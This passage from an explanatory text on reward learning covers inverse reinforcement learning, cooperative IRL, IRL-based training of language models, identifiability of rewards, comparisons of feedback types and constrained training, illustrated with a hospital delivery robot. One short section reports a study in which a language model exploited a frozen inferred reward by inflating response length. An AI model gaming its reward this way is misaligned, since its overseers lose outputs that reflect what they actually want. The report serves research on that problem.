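When reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of this likelihood is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. The two totals are equal at the best weights. This is the same condition Abbeel and Ng used, with the addition of a model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

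This formula is the later, causal version of the method. The 2008 version, which assigned probabilities to whole trajectories, had a flaw in environments that involve chance. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the flaw as "bonus entropy", meaning that the method gave credit for randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices. This could draw a policy towards unpredictable parts of the environment. Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness of the choices. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it conditions each choice only on what the agent could know at the time. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when the outcome of every action is certain, as when a language model adds a word to a text.

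For the robot, the only unknown is the collision weight. At a weight of 0 the model predicts 0.090 collisions a trip, far more than the porters' 0.021, so the fit raises the weight. At 30 the prediction is 0.049, and at 60 it matches. The engineers can also read the answer off two of the shares, because the logarithm of the ratio between the middle and short routes equals the difference in their values:

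ln(82/5) = 2.8 = (6 − 0.02w) − (8 − 0.10w), so w = 60

A robot trained on this reward takes the middle route every time. The robot's average true value is 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the porters, because the model treated their trips through the waiting area as noise and the robot does not repeat them. The calculation requires the engineers to know the collision rates, perhaps from incident reports, and to assume that the porters know them too.

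### Copying the actions directly

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, without inferring a reward. It maximises the same kind of sum as L(w), but over policies of any form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that behaviour cloning needs no interaction with the environment. IRL usually needs a lot of interaction, because the policy has to be trained further after each new guess at the reward.

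Copying becomes less reliable over long tasks, because the copy's errors take it into situations that no demonstrator was in. Suppose steering down a corridor takes 100 steps, the copy makes an error on one step in 1,000, and a single error spoils the rest of the trip. On average it loses about 5 steps a trip. In a corridor twice as long it loses about 20, four times as many. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a general result that the bound on behaviour cloning's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. An agent that practises with an inferred reward encounters the results of its own errors and can learn to correct them.

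A reward also applies to situations that the demonstrations never covered. If the middle corridor closes, a robot with a collision weight of 60 can work out that the long route is better. If the robot moves to the emergency ward, where speed matters three times as much, engineers can triple the weight on time and leave the collision weight alone. A clone can only imitate the porters' old habits. The extra work of IRL therefore makes most sense when conditions will change, when small errors build up, or when the agent could outperform its teachers. For a short task that good demonstrators have covered thoroughly, copying takes less work and may be just as good.

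### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

Suppose the porters are noisier than the engineers think, and choose routes with probability proportional to exp(half the true value). They take the middle route on 60% of trips, the long route on 25% and the short route on 15%. The engineers still assume the original rule, so the ratio of middle to short gives a collision weight of 42.5, the ratio of long to short gives 55, and the ratio of middle to long gives 105. The three estimates disagree, so the engineers can tell that their model is wrong. If they had used only the first ratio, they would have valued the short route at 3.75 and the long route at 3, and built a robot that takes the middle route but wrongly switches to the short one when the middle corridor closes. Fitting all the shares at once by maximum likelihood gives a weight of about 49, which leads to the same mistake.

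In this case, the engineers can easily fix the model by also estimating the value of a minute from the data. They find half a point for a minute and 30 points for a collision, so a collision counts as much as 60 minutes, which is correct. But three routes give only two independent ratios, and the new model uses both, so no data remain to reveal a further error.

Other errors cannot be detected from the demonstrations. Porters who weigh a collision at 60 points but believe collisions happen half as often as they do will behave exactly like porters who weigh it at 30 and know the true rates, so recording more trips would not distinguish the two. The difference matters because at 30 points the robot again takes the short route when the middle one closes.

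Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that this problem is completely general. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner that is rewarded for doing exactly what the person did. It also fits a planner that has the opposite reward and always does the worst thing, and one that ignores reward altogether. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out, because they are very simple and a realistic account of human values and biases is complicated. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as an impossibility theorem: a learner that infers the reward and the planner together, and prefers pairs that are jointly simple, will always admit degenerate solutions.

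The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour with no assumptions about people except simplicity, so most replies add other knowledge. The hospital could, for example, ask the porters how often they think collisions happen, or post the true rates at the pharmacy door. Engineers can also assume that people are fairly competent at familiar tasks, which excludes the porter who always does the worst thing. That assumption is plausible, but it has to come from outside the recordings, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

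Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward. Their proof assumes a particular entropy-based model of the demonstrator, so it isn't evidence that the model is right.

Researchers have also tried to make models of the demonstrator more realistic. According to Skalse and Abate, some models now account for people's dislike of risk or the way they discount delayed rewards. They cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

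Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from three standard models of behaviour (perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and a similar noisy rule called Boltzmann rationality) before the inferred reward becomes faulty. In an earlier conference paper, they concluded that very mild departures can produce very large errors. The hospital example partly supports this, since the wrong noise level was harmless until a corridor closed. Skalse and Abate also point out that the inferred reward has to match the person's real one if the aim is to find out what somebody wants, but not if the aim is only to imitate.

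### Agents that stay uncertain

In the methods so far, the robot watches, settles on a reward and then acts on it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2016, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a game with two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the person's reward, although only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these as it sees the person act. Both players try to maximise

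E[Σ γᵗ r_θ(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R)]

where θ stands for the person's preferences and the two actions belong to the human (H) and the robot (R).

A robot that is uncertain about the objective has a reason to ask. Suppose the middle corridor is closed and the robot thinks the collision weight is equally likely to be 40 or 60. Both remaining routes then have an expected value of 3. If the robot asks a porter first, it can take the short route when the answer is 40, for a value of 4, and the long route when the answer is 60, for a value of 3. The average is 3.5, so an answer is worth waiting up to half a minute for. A robot that has settled on a weight of 42.5 has no reason to ask, and takes the short route through the waiting area.

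The person also has a reason to teach. If a porter just does her job, she takes the middle route, and the robot can infer only that the weight lies between 25 and 150. She could drive the long route instead, to show the robot what to do when the middle corridor is closed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to teach a task is not always to demonstrate it as an expert would do it alone.

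But a lesson works only if the robot recognises it as one. A robot that mistakes the porter's detour for ordinary work will conclude that collisions carry a penalty of at least 150 points. The theory avoids this by assuming that each player knows how the other chooses actions, that the person knows her own preferences, and that these preferences don't change. It also assumes that the robot initially gives the true weight some probability. If the robot considers only weights of 20 and 40, the short route scores higher than the long one in both cases, so it has no reason to ask. The approach therefore still needs a correct model of the person. Its advantage is that a robot that knows what it is unsure of can act on that uncertainty, for example by asking.

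### Demonstrations in language-model training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of behaviour cloning, a language model learns from demonstrations by predicting expert responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, the SFT objective is equivalent to that of an existing IRL method, although researchers had long treated SFT as plain copying. This equivalence means that a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token, which engineers can extract and use for further training.

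Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used IRL to teach models to reason from data that contained only questions and expert answers. The answers don't show the reasoning behind them, and calculating how probable a model makes an answer would mean adding up every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The researchers avoided the sum by learning a reward r for answers, with a policy trained under the same KL penalty as in RLHF. To make the expert answers as likely as possible, they adjust the reward's parameters in the direction

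(1/β) · (average ∇r on expert answers − average ∇r on the model's own answers)

This raises the reward for what experts write and lowers it for what the model currently writes, much as the robot's model was adjusted towards the porters' collision figures.

One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons and answers a question. As the critic, it receives that answer alongside the expert's, reasons again, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a point for picking correctly, the policy earns a point when the critic picks wrongly, and a tie earns each a partial reward. The researchers also kept old answers in the critic's training data so that it would still detect faults it had learned to spot earlier.

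They trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematical problems. The third task is writing poems, which GPT-5 compared with poems by an expert.

| Training | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poems that beat the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
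| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, preferring the expert | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| IRL with a critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | No checker exists |

IRL also beat the best other method without an answer checker, which reached 49.3% on DeepMath. It came close to the method with a checker on Countdown but stayed well behind it on the harder problems. In tests on DeepMath with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 35.4% without the store of old answers. After training, using the critic to pick the best of 16 attempts in a knockout tournament raised the smaller model's accuracy to 53.6%.

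The gains are large compared with the error margins, but those margins cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The models are small by current standards, and the poetry result depends on GPT-5's judgments. The critic's reward also cannot be interpreted in the way a collision weight can, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work.

Two other projects do produce readable rewards. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, had language models write the reward as program code and improve it by evolutionary search until it explained expert behaviour, including in AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward from eight named features of a response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. With 4,000 demonstrations, a model trained by SFT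 beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. (Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and another language model judged the results.)

They also found that the model exploited their reward. When they fitted the reward once and then froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the reward had a positive weight on length. The expert responses averaged 532 tokens. The win rate fell to 58.1%. Refitting the reward against the model's latest responses kept the average near 648 tokens. A reward inferred from demonstrations can go wrong under heavy optimisation, just as one learned from comparisons can, and fresh data help in both cases.

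### RLHF as reward inference

RLHF and IRL both assume that people's choices depend on a hidden reward, find the reward that makes those choices most probable, and train a policy on it. They also use the same formula, because the Bradley–Terry model is the exponential choice rule with two options.

A judge with the hospital's true values prefers the middle route to the short one 94 times for every 6 times they prefer the short one, and a porter with the same values drives the middle route on 82 trips for every 5 on the short one. Both ratios are about 16 to 1, which implies a difference of 2.8 points between the routes. Sun and van der Schaar list the two approaches as neighbouring settings that both use a learned reward, with no external one, but differ in whether the dataset contains behaviour or preferences.

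A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result. IRL also assumes that the porter chose among all the available routes and knew roughly where each would lead. If she avoided the waiting area only because of a hospital rule, IRL would wrongly infer that she strongly dislikes collisions. RLHF assumes that the judge can see what matters in two recordings, but it does not need a model of how the judge would plan a trip.

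A demonstration is also evidence against rewards that favour actions the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. No porter leaves a parcel outside the pharmacy door, although it would save the whole journey, so a reward that favours doing so explains their behaviour badly. IRL can rule this out from the porters' trips alone, provided the engineers included it among the porters' possible actions, whereas judges can reject it only after the robot has done it.

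## What comparisons and demonstrations reveal about the objective

Engineers can use the same exponential rule to infer a reward from comparisons or demonstrations, so they can measure how far each narrows the range of possible rewards, and can use both at once. The hospital could film trips for nurses to compare, record porters at work, or do both. It could also learn from the moments when somebody steers the robot onto another route or presses its stop button.

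### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices that a person makes with the reward in mind. To learn from a choice, engineers need the set of options the person had, and a rule that assigns a robot trajectory to each option. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp(ρ · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(ρ · R(ψ(c′)))

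where ψ(c) is the trajectory assigned to option c, R is its return, and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality coefficient ρ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At ρ = 0 the choices are random, and as ρ grows the person almost never errs. With two options and ρ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

In a comparison, the person chooses between the two recordings on the screen. A demonstrator chooses from all the trips she could have made. Someone who pushes a robot arm aside chooses from all possible pushes, and each push corresponds to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. A simpler version treats the correction as a comparison in which the person prefers the improved path to the original. With an emergency stop, the person chooses between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which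 the robot stays where it is until the trip would have ended.

If people never err, each choice sets a bound on the robot's collision weight *w*, the number of points that a collision subtracts.

| Feedback | Options | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A porter demonstrates the middle route | All three routes | *w* is between 25 and 150 |
| A nurse prefers the long route to the short one | Long, short | *w* is at least 50 |
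| A porter moves the robot from the short route to the middle one | The robot's route, the improved route | *w* is at least 25 |
| A nurse stops the robot just before a certain collision | Stop, carry on | *w* is at least 10 |

The stop implies little because the alternative was so bad. It sacrifices a delivery worth 10 points, so it shows only that a collision is worse than a lost delivery. Doing nothing is also a choice, and if a nurse knows the collision rates and still lets the robot set off on the short route, she has accepted 0.1 expected collisions to save the delivery. Her weight on a collision is therefore at most 100.

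Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to evidence that people give unintentionally. An untrodden carpet suggests that people have been walking round it. The kind of feedback someone chooses is also informative, since a person who presses the stop button could have corrected the robot instead. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, engineers can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. But if engineers are wrong about which options a person had, they infer the wrong reward, as with the porter who avoided the waiting area only because of a hospital rule.

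### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Watching the flawless porter drive the middle route another thousand times would not narrow the weight's range of 25 to 150. This doesn't matter while the middle route is open, because the robot takes that route at every weight in the range. If builders close it, the robot takes the short route at weights below 50 and the long route at weights above 50. The demonstrations don't show which side of 50 the weight is on, but the nurse's comparison of the long and short routes does.

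Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this reasoning general. A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards would produce exactly the same data, however much of it the engineers collect. This is harmless if those rewards also lead to the same behaviour in use. Writing *f*(R) for the data that a reward R produces and *g*(R) for the behaviour the engineers want to compute from it, the data are sufficient when

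*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) implies *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂)

So whether a data source is good enough depends on what the reward is for. The demonstrations and the comparison together put the weight between 50 and 150, which is precise enough for a closed corridor. It isn't precise enough for the emergency ward, where speed matters three times as much and the robot should switch from the short route to the middle one at a weight of 75. The engineers would need another comparison there between the short and middle routes for urgent medicine. Staff with a weight of 60 would choose the short route, which would narrow the range to between 50 and 75.

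Some ambiguity is always harmless in this sense. Suppose a reward gives the robot 5 points for reaching a halfway marker and takes them back when it moves on. Over a whole trip these cancel out. The general form, known as potential shaping, is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns a number to every state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

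Demonstrations leave a more troublesome ambiguity, even if the demonstrator errs in exactly the way the engineers assume. They depend on the average reward of each action, not on which outcomes produced it. Porters would behave identically under a reward that subtracts 60 points for a collision and one that subtracts a flat 6 points for each trip on the short route and 1.2 for each trip on the middle route. Now suppose the hospital clears most of the seats out of the waiting area, and collisions there fall to one trip in a hundred. The short route's true value rises to 7.4, but a robot that learned the flat penalties still values it at 2 and keeps to the middle route. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward learned this way can take any value for actions whose effects change. Engineers who assume from the start that only minutes and collisions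 matter would rule out the flat penalties, but they would be supplying that knowledge themselves.

A judge could expose the flat charge by comparing two recordings of the short route, one with a collision and one without. But comparisons from a judge who never errs reveal only the order of the recordings: a collision-free short trip beats a collision-free middle trip, which beats a long trip, and any trip with a collision comes last. Every collision weight above 5 gives this same order, so the comparisons can't distinguish a weight of 10, which makes the short route best, from a weight of 200, which makes the long route best. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as one of the few data sources that can fail to determine the best policy even in the environment where the engineers collected them, if that environment involves chance.

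In theory, a judge's errors supply the missing information, as they did when 94 choices out of 100 revealed a difference of about 2.8 points, but some errors are too rare to observe in practice. A judge with a weight of 60 would prefer a short trip with a collision to a clean long trip about once in 8 × 10²³ comparisons. Errors this rare still provide information under the theorems, which assume unlimited data. The hospital would do better to ask its judges to compare 100 trips on the short route, about ten of them with collisions, with 100 clean trips on the long route. A single answer preferring the long route would show that the judge's weight is above 50.

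Combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone if each can distinguish between rewards that the other cannot. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data in several environments.

### How far each query narrows the reward

The hospital can't collect unlimited data, so it also matters how quickly each kind of feedback helps. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from a teacher who never errs. Each choice by such a teacher becomes one or more inequalities of the form

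w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

w is the list of reward weights, and Φ now stands for the discounted feature totals of a trajectory, such as its minutes and collisions. Each inequality rules out part of the set of possible weights. The researchers measured how much of this set remained after between 1 and 20 randomly chosen queries in a small gridworld (a simulated floor of squares) with two features. They repeated this 100 times for each number of queries.

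| Amount of feedback | Narrows the reward most | Second | Third | Narrows it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five queries | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
| Unlimited | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Emergency stops |

With little data, demonstrations reveal more about the objective than comparisons do, because each demonstration implies many comparisons. A porter who takes the middle of three routes ranks it above the other two, and in a building with 50 routes she would rank it above 49. But however often she drives, her choice never shows whether she prefers the short route or the long one. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two that start in different places, so enough of them will reveal more than demonstrations can.

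The measured curves do not reach that point. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries, but demonstrations stayed ahead throughout. Corrections and stops levelled off early because new queries began to repeat what earlier ones had shown. A correction compares only trajectories with the same starting point, and a stop compares a trip only with a shortened version of itself.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow the reward further than unlimited feedback of any of the other three kinds. The proof is short because they define the other kinds as restricted comparisons. The full set of comparisons therefore provides all the information that the others could, and strictly more if at least one comparison adds something new. The order of the other three comes from the example gridworld and may differ elsewhere.

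The ranking for five queries also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each. A porter needs four minutes to drive the middle route once. In that time, a judge as quick as those in Christiano and colleagues' study could make at least 48 comparisons of short clips. If the hospital budgets in hours of staff time, demonstrations could lose their early advantage.

### Why one building may not be enough

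Suppose the hospital staff also want the robot to keep quiet near sleeping patients, but none of the three routes passes a bedroom. Every route then scores the same on noise, so the robot can't learn how much noise matters from any demonstration, comparison, correction or stop in this building. Even after learning all it can from that feedback, it could still speed noisily past bedrooms in another building.

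Larian and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a change in the weights, such as a change in the weight on noise, doesn't affect the difference in reward between any two trajectories in the first building, engineers can add any amount of it to the true weights without contradicting feedback from that building. If it does affect the difference between two trajectories in a second building, a large enough change will reverse their order. More feedback from the first building can't prevent this, but a single well-chosen comparison in the second might.

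To test whether a teacher could exploit this, the researchers generated 50 gridworlds of 6 by 6 squares with the same reward but different layouts, and held out ten of them from teaching. They did the same with 50 layouts of a grid containing lava, where the reward subtracted points for distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to it and each step taken. They ran the procedure with 10 random seeds, drawing new layouts, a new split and new feedback each time.

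The teaching algorithm first chooses the layouts that can expose the most new inequalities, then the most informative queries within them. The baseline spread the same number of queries over the layouts at random. The measure on the held-out layouts was regret, which is the return an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

In the plain gridworlds, the algorithm reduced regret to zero with every kind of feedback, while the baseline always left substantial regret. In the lava grids, the algorithm reduced regret to nearly zero, although in one set of layouts that the researchers mapped individually, average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three kinds of feedback. The algorithm also needed fewer layouts. With stops in the lava grids, it used an average of 12.0, compared with 15.0 for the baseline. With demonstrations, the averages were 5.5 and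 7.1.

With random queries in the lava grids, emergency stops did better than comparisons, although stops had been the weakest kind of feedback in the first experiment. Touching lava had by far the largest weight in the reward, at −8 compared with −2 for being next to it. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, so they gave direct information about that weight. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons gave no information about it. For the hospital, a few stops just before collisions could be more useful than hundreds of comparisons between uneventful trips. When the algorithm chose the queries, comparisons did at least as well as stops.

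These results show what an ideal teacher could achieve. The algorithm has access to the true reward and every training layout, and uses them to decide what to ask. The hospital's engineers don't know the collision weight, so they can't tell in advance which comparison will best reveal it. They can still vary the buildings and look for pairs of trips that differ in one important respect.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

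Demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards quickly and comparisons can keep narrowing them down, so it seems natural to start with demonstrations and then switch to comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that could choose its next query. At each of ten steps, the robot picked the demonstration or comparison that it expected to leave the fewest candidate rewards. The researchers used eight gridworlds of 25 by 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

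In experiments with simulated people who made no mistakes, demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. With both available, the robot ended with lower regret than with demonstrations alone and reached that level in fewer steps than with comparisons alone.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons in a hand-designed procedure. They first trained an agent to imitate an expert player, then trained it further using a reward model learned from comparisons of its own play. They tested the method on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A program with access to the game's score supplied the comparisons in most experiments, and human judges supplied them in some.

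Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely scores by acting at random, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

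Demonstrations helped narrow the reward, and they also took the agent to places where its choices mattered. An agent that wanders near the start of a game produces clips that all look equally bad, so a judge can't usefully compare them. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, already helped a lot. But in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, agents did worse with demonstrations than without them.

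In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between two descriptions. The researchers trained reward models on this feedback, with 10,000 examples of each kind per dataset, and then trained agents on the reward models.

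Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two kinds of description generally did best, although demonstrations did better in one swimming task. Averaging the reward models for all six kinds matched the best single kind for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, but for the two-legged Walker2d it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

The match between the learned reward and the true one was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In the Humanoid task, agents trained on demonstrations came near expert level even though their learned reward matched the true one badly. In the Ant task, rewards that matched well still produced mediocre agents. The Humanoid result is to be expected if many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

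But the success of descriptions is weak evidence of how well they would work when people provide them. The simulation produced each description by grouping similar moments and averaging their true rewards, so the reward model learned from something very close to the true reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect in practice. A hospital employee could not score thousands of clusters of sensor readings and motor commands.

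Simulations like these can show how much information a kind of feedback would contain if people gave it as assumed, but not how long people take, whether they get tired, or whether they understand what they are looking at. Even simulated mistakes come from a formula. Metz and colleagues mostly added random noise from a bell curve, and call for replacing it with studies of real people.

### When people make mistakes

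Real people may be better at judging behaviour than at demonstrating it, or the reverse. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examined how human error affects which kind of feedback is more informative. In simulated gridworlds, demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people were very noisy, even though both kinds of feedback had the same rationality coefficient.

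The robot example shows why. Suppose the collision weight is equally likely to be 10, 60 or 200, and the best route is then the short, middle or long one, respectively. We can measure what the engineers learn in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Rationality coefficient | One demonstration | Comparison of short with long |
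|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (no errors) | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| ρ = 1 | 0.70 bits | 0.66 bits |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.06 bits | 0.10 bits |

A flawless porter's route identifies the weight completely, while a comparison has only two possible answers. But a porter who chooses almost at random will often take the middle route, which is close to the best whatever the weight and so gives little information about it. The engineers can leave that route out of a comparison and offer only the two routes whose values differ most between the possible weights.

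Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the best query depends on how many mistakes people make with each kind of feedback, so starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons is not a reliable rule. Engineers often set the coefficient that represents human reliability to 1 for every kind of feedback. A robot with this setting may keep requesting demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them, and it will infer too much from those demonstrations. In these experiments, overestimating people's reliability did much more damage than underestimating it.

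The researchers also tested this on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using controls that slipped. Estimating the coefficient made little difference to learning from comparisons, because people's comparisons were already close to optimal. It improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study had too few people and too awkward an interface to establish which kind of feedback is usually better, but it does show that the early advantage of demonstrations in the simulations depended partly on the task being easy to demonstrate.

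To estimate the coefficient, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward and counted how often they failed to follow it. The hospital could do the same by telling porters and nurses to treat a collision as a loss of exactly 10 points, then recording their routes and comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that this method relies on people adopting an invented objective. A nurse, for example, may find it hard to treat a patient's bruised shin as equal to ten minutes' delay.

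## Training under explicit limits

In constrained training, engineers specify a cost and a limit on it, and the training procedure works out how heavily to weigh that cost. This approach draws on knowledge people may already have. For example, a nurse may know how many bruised shins a hospital will tolerate without being able to say how many minutes of delay would be worth accepting to prevent one.

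### How a limit differs from a penalty

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) stays within the limit d. When a problem is small and engineers know all its probabilities, they can find the best policy exactly with linear programming. The hospital robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand.

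With a penalty, the problem is instead to maximise J(π) − wC(π) for a fixed weight w. As w rises, the robot switches from the short route to the middle one at w = 25 and to the long one at w = 150, so its collision rate drops straight from 0.10 to 0.02 and then to 0.

Under the limit of 0.03, the best policy is a mixture. The robot takes the short route on 12.5% of trips and the middle route on the rest, which gives exactly 0.03 expected collisions and a task reward of 6.25, compared with 6 for the middle route alone. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. At exactly 25 the robot is indifferent between the two routes, and on either side of 25 it always prefers one of them. (An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a CMDP may not.)

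The limit still holds when circumstances change. On the emergency ward, where task rewards are three times as large, the best policy under the limit is the same mixture as before, whereas with a fixed penalty of 60 the robot always takes the short route. If builders close the middle corridor, the robot takes the short route on 30% of trips and the long route on the rest, and still averages 0.03 collisions.

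But that last policy is worse for the hospital than always taking the long route. At 60 points a collision, it has a true value of 2.7, compared with 3 for the long route. With all three corridors open, the mixture has a value of 4.45, compared with 4.8 for the middle route. The robot uses up the whole limit because its objective doesn't reward having fewer collisions than the limit allows. A hospital with a rough idea of the right penalty can subtract 60 points for each collision and also impose the limit. The robot then takes the middle route on ordinary trips, and the limit changes its behaviour only on the emergency ward, where it keeps the short route to one trip in eight.

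Achiam and colleagues show that guessing a penalty can fail badly. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle that lay partly outside a safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Multiplier methods, also called Lagrangian methods, turn the fixed penalty into a number that changes during training. The agent trains to maximise J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the multiplier. After each batch of experience, the program updates the multiplier:

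λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit, falls while it is below, and never becomes negative. The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the hospital's engineers start the multiplier at 0 and use a step size of 100, and each batch contains enough trips to measure the collision rate accurately. After each update, the robot switches to whichever route is then best.

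| Batch | Multiplier | Route | Collisions a trip | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 7, 14, 21 | Short | 0.10 | +7 each time |
| 5–8 | 28, 27, 26, 25 | Middle | 0.02 | −1 each time |
| 9 | 24 | Short | 0.10 | +7 |
| 10–16 | 31 down to 25 | Middle | 0.02 | −1 each time |
| 17 | 24 | Short | 0.10 | +7 |

From the ninth batch onwards, the pattern repeats every eight batches, with one on the short route and seven on the middle route. This is the 12.5% mixture, and it averages exactly 0.03 collisions a trip. The average has to match the limit because the multiplier can return to the same value only if the violations and the margins cancel out. But in one batch out of eight, the robot collides more than three times as often as the limit allows. At 1,000 trips a batch, the first four batches would produce about 400 collisions, where the limit allows 120. If the engineers stop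 training and keep the latest policy, they may also end up with the one that always takes the short route.

A different step size doesn't solve the problem. With a step size of 10, the robot would spend 36 batches on the short route before the multiplier passed 25. With a step size of 3,000, the first update would raise the multiplier to 210, and the robot would switch to the long route. Achiam and colleagues warn of both failures. They also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, which kept the agent safe but could greatly reduce its return. With that starting value and a step size of 100, the hospital robot would spend 284 batches on the long route.

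Even a cautious start may not be enough, because the agent can learn a new skill that makes violations more rewarding. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

The update rule above responds only to the accumulated total of past violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added two terms in 2020, one that responds to the size of the current violation and one that responds to how quickly the cost is changing. This combination, known in control engineering as PID control, should make the multiplier overshoot less.

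The evidence that PID control improves on the plain multiplier is mixed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares violation rates during training on three simulated driving tasks. The rates were 90%, 47% and 81% with the plain multiplier, and 85%, 53% and 72% with the PID version. A newer method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), reduced them to 50%, 21% and 47%. The rates varied a lot between runs, so the small differences between the first two methods may mean little. The improvement from ADRC is clearer, but it still exceeded the limit about half the time on two of the tasks.

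### Keeping each update within the limit

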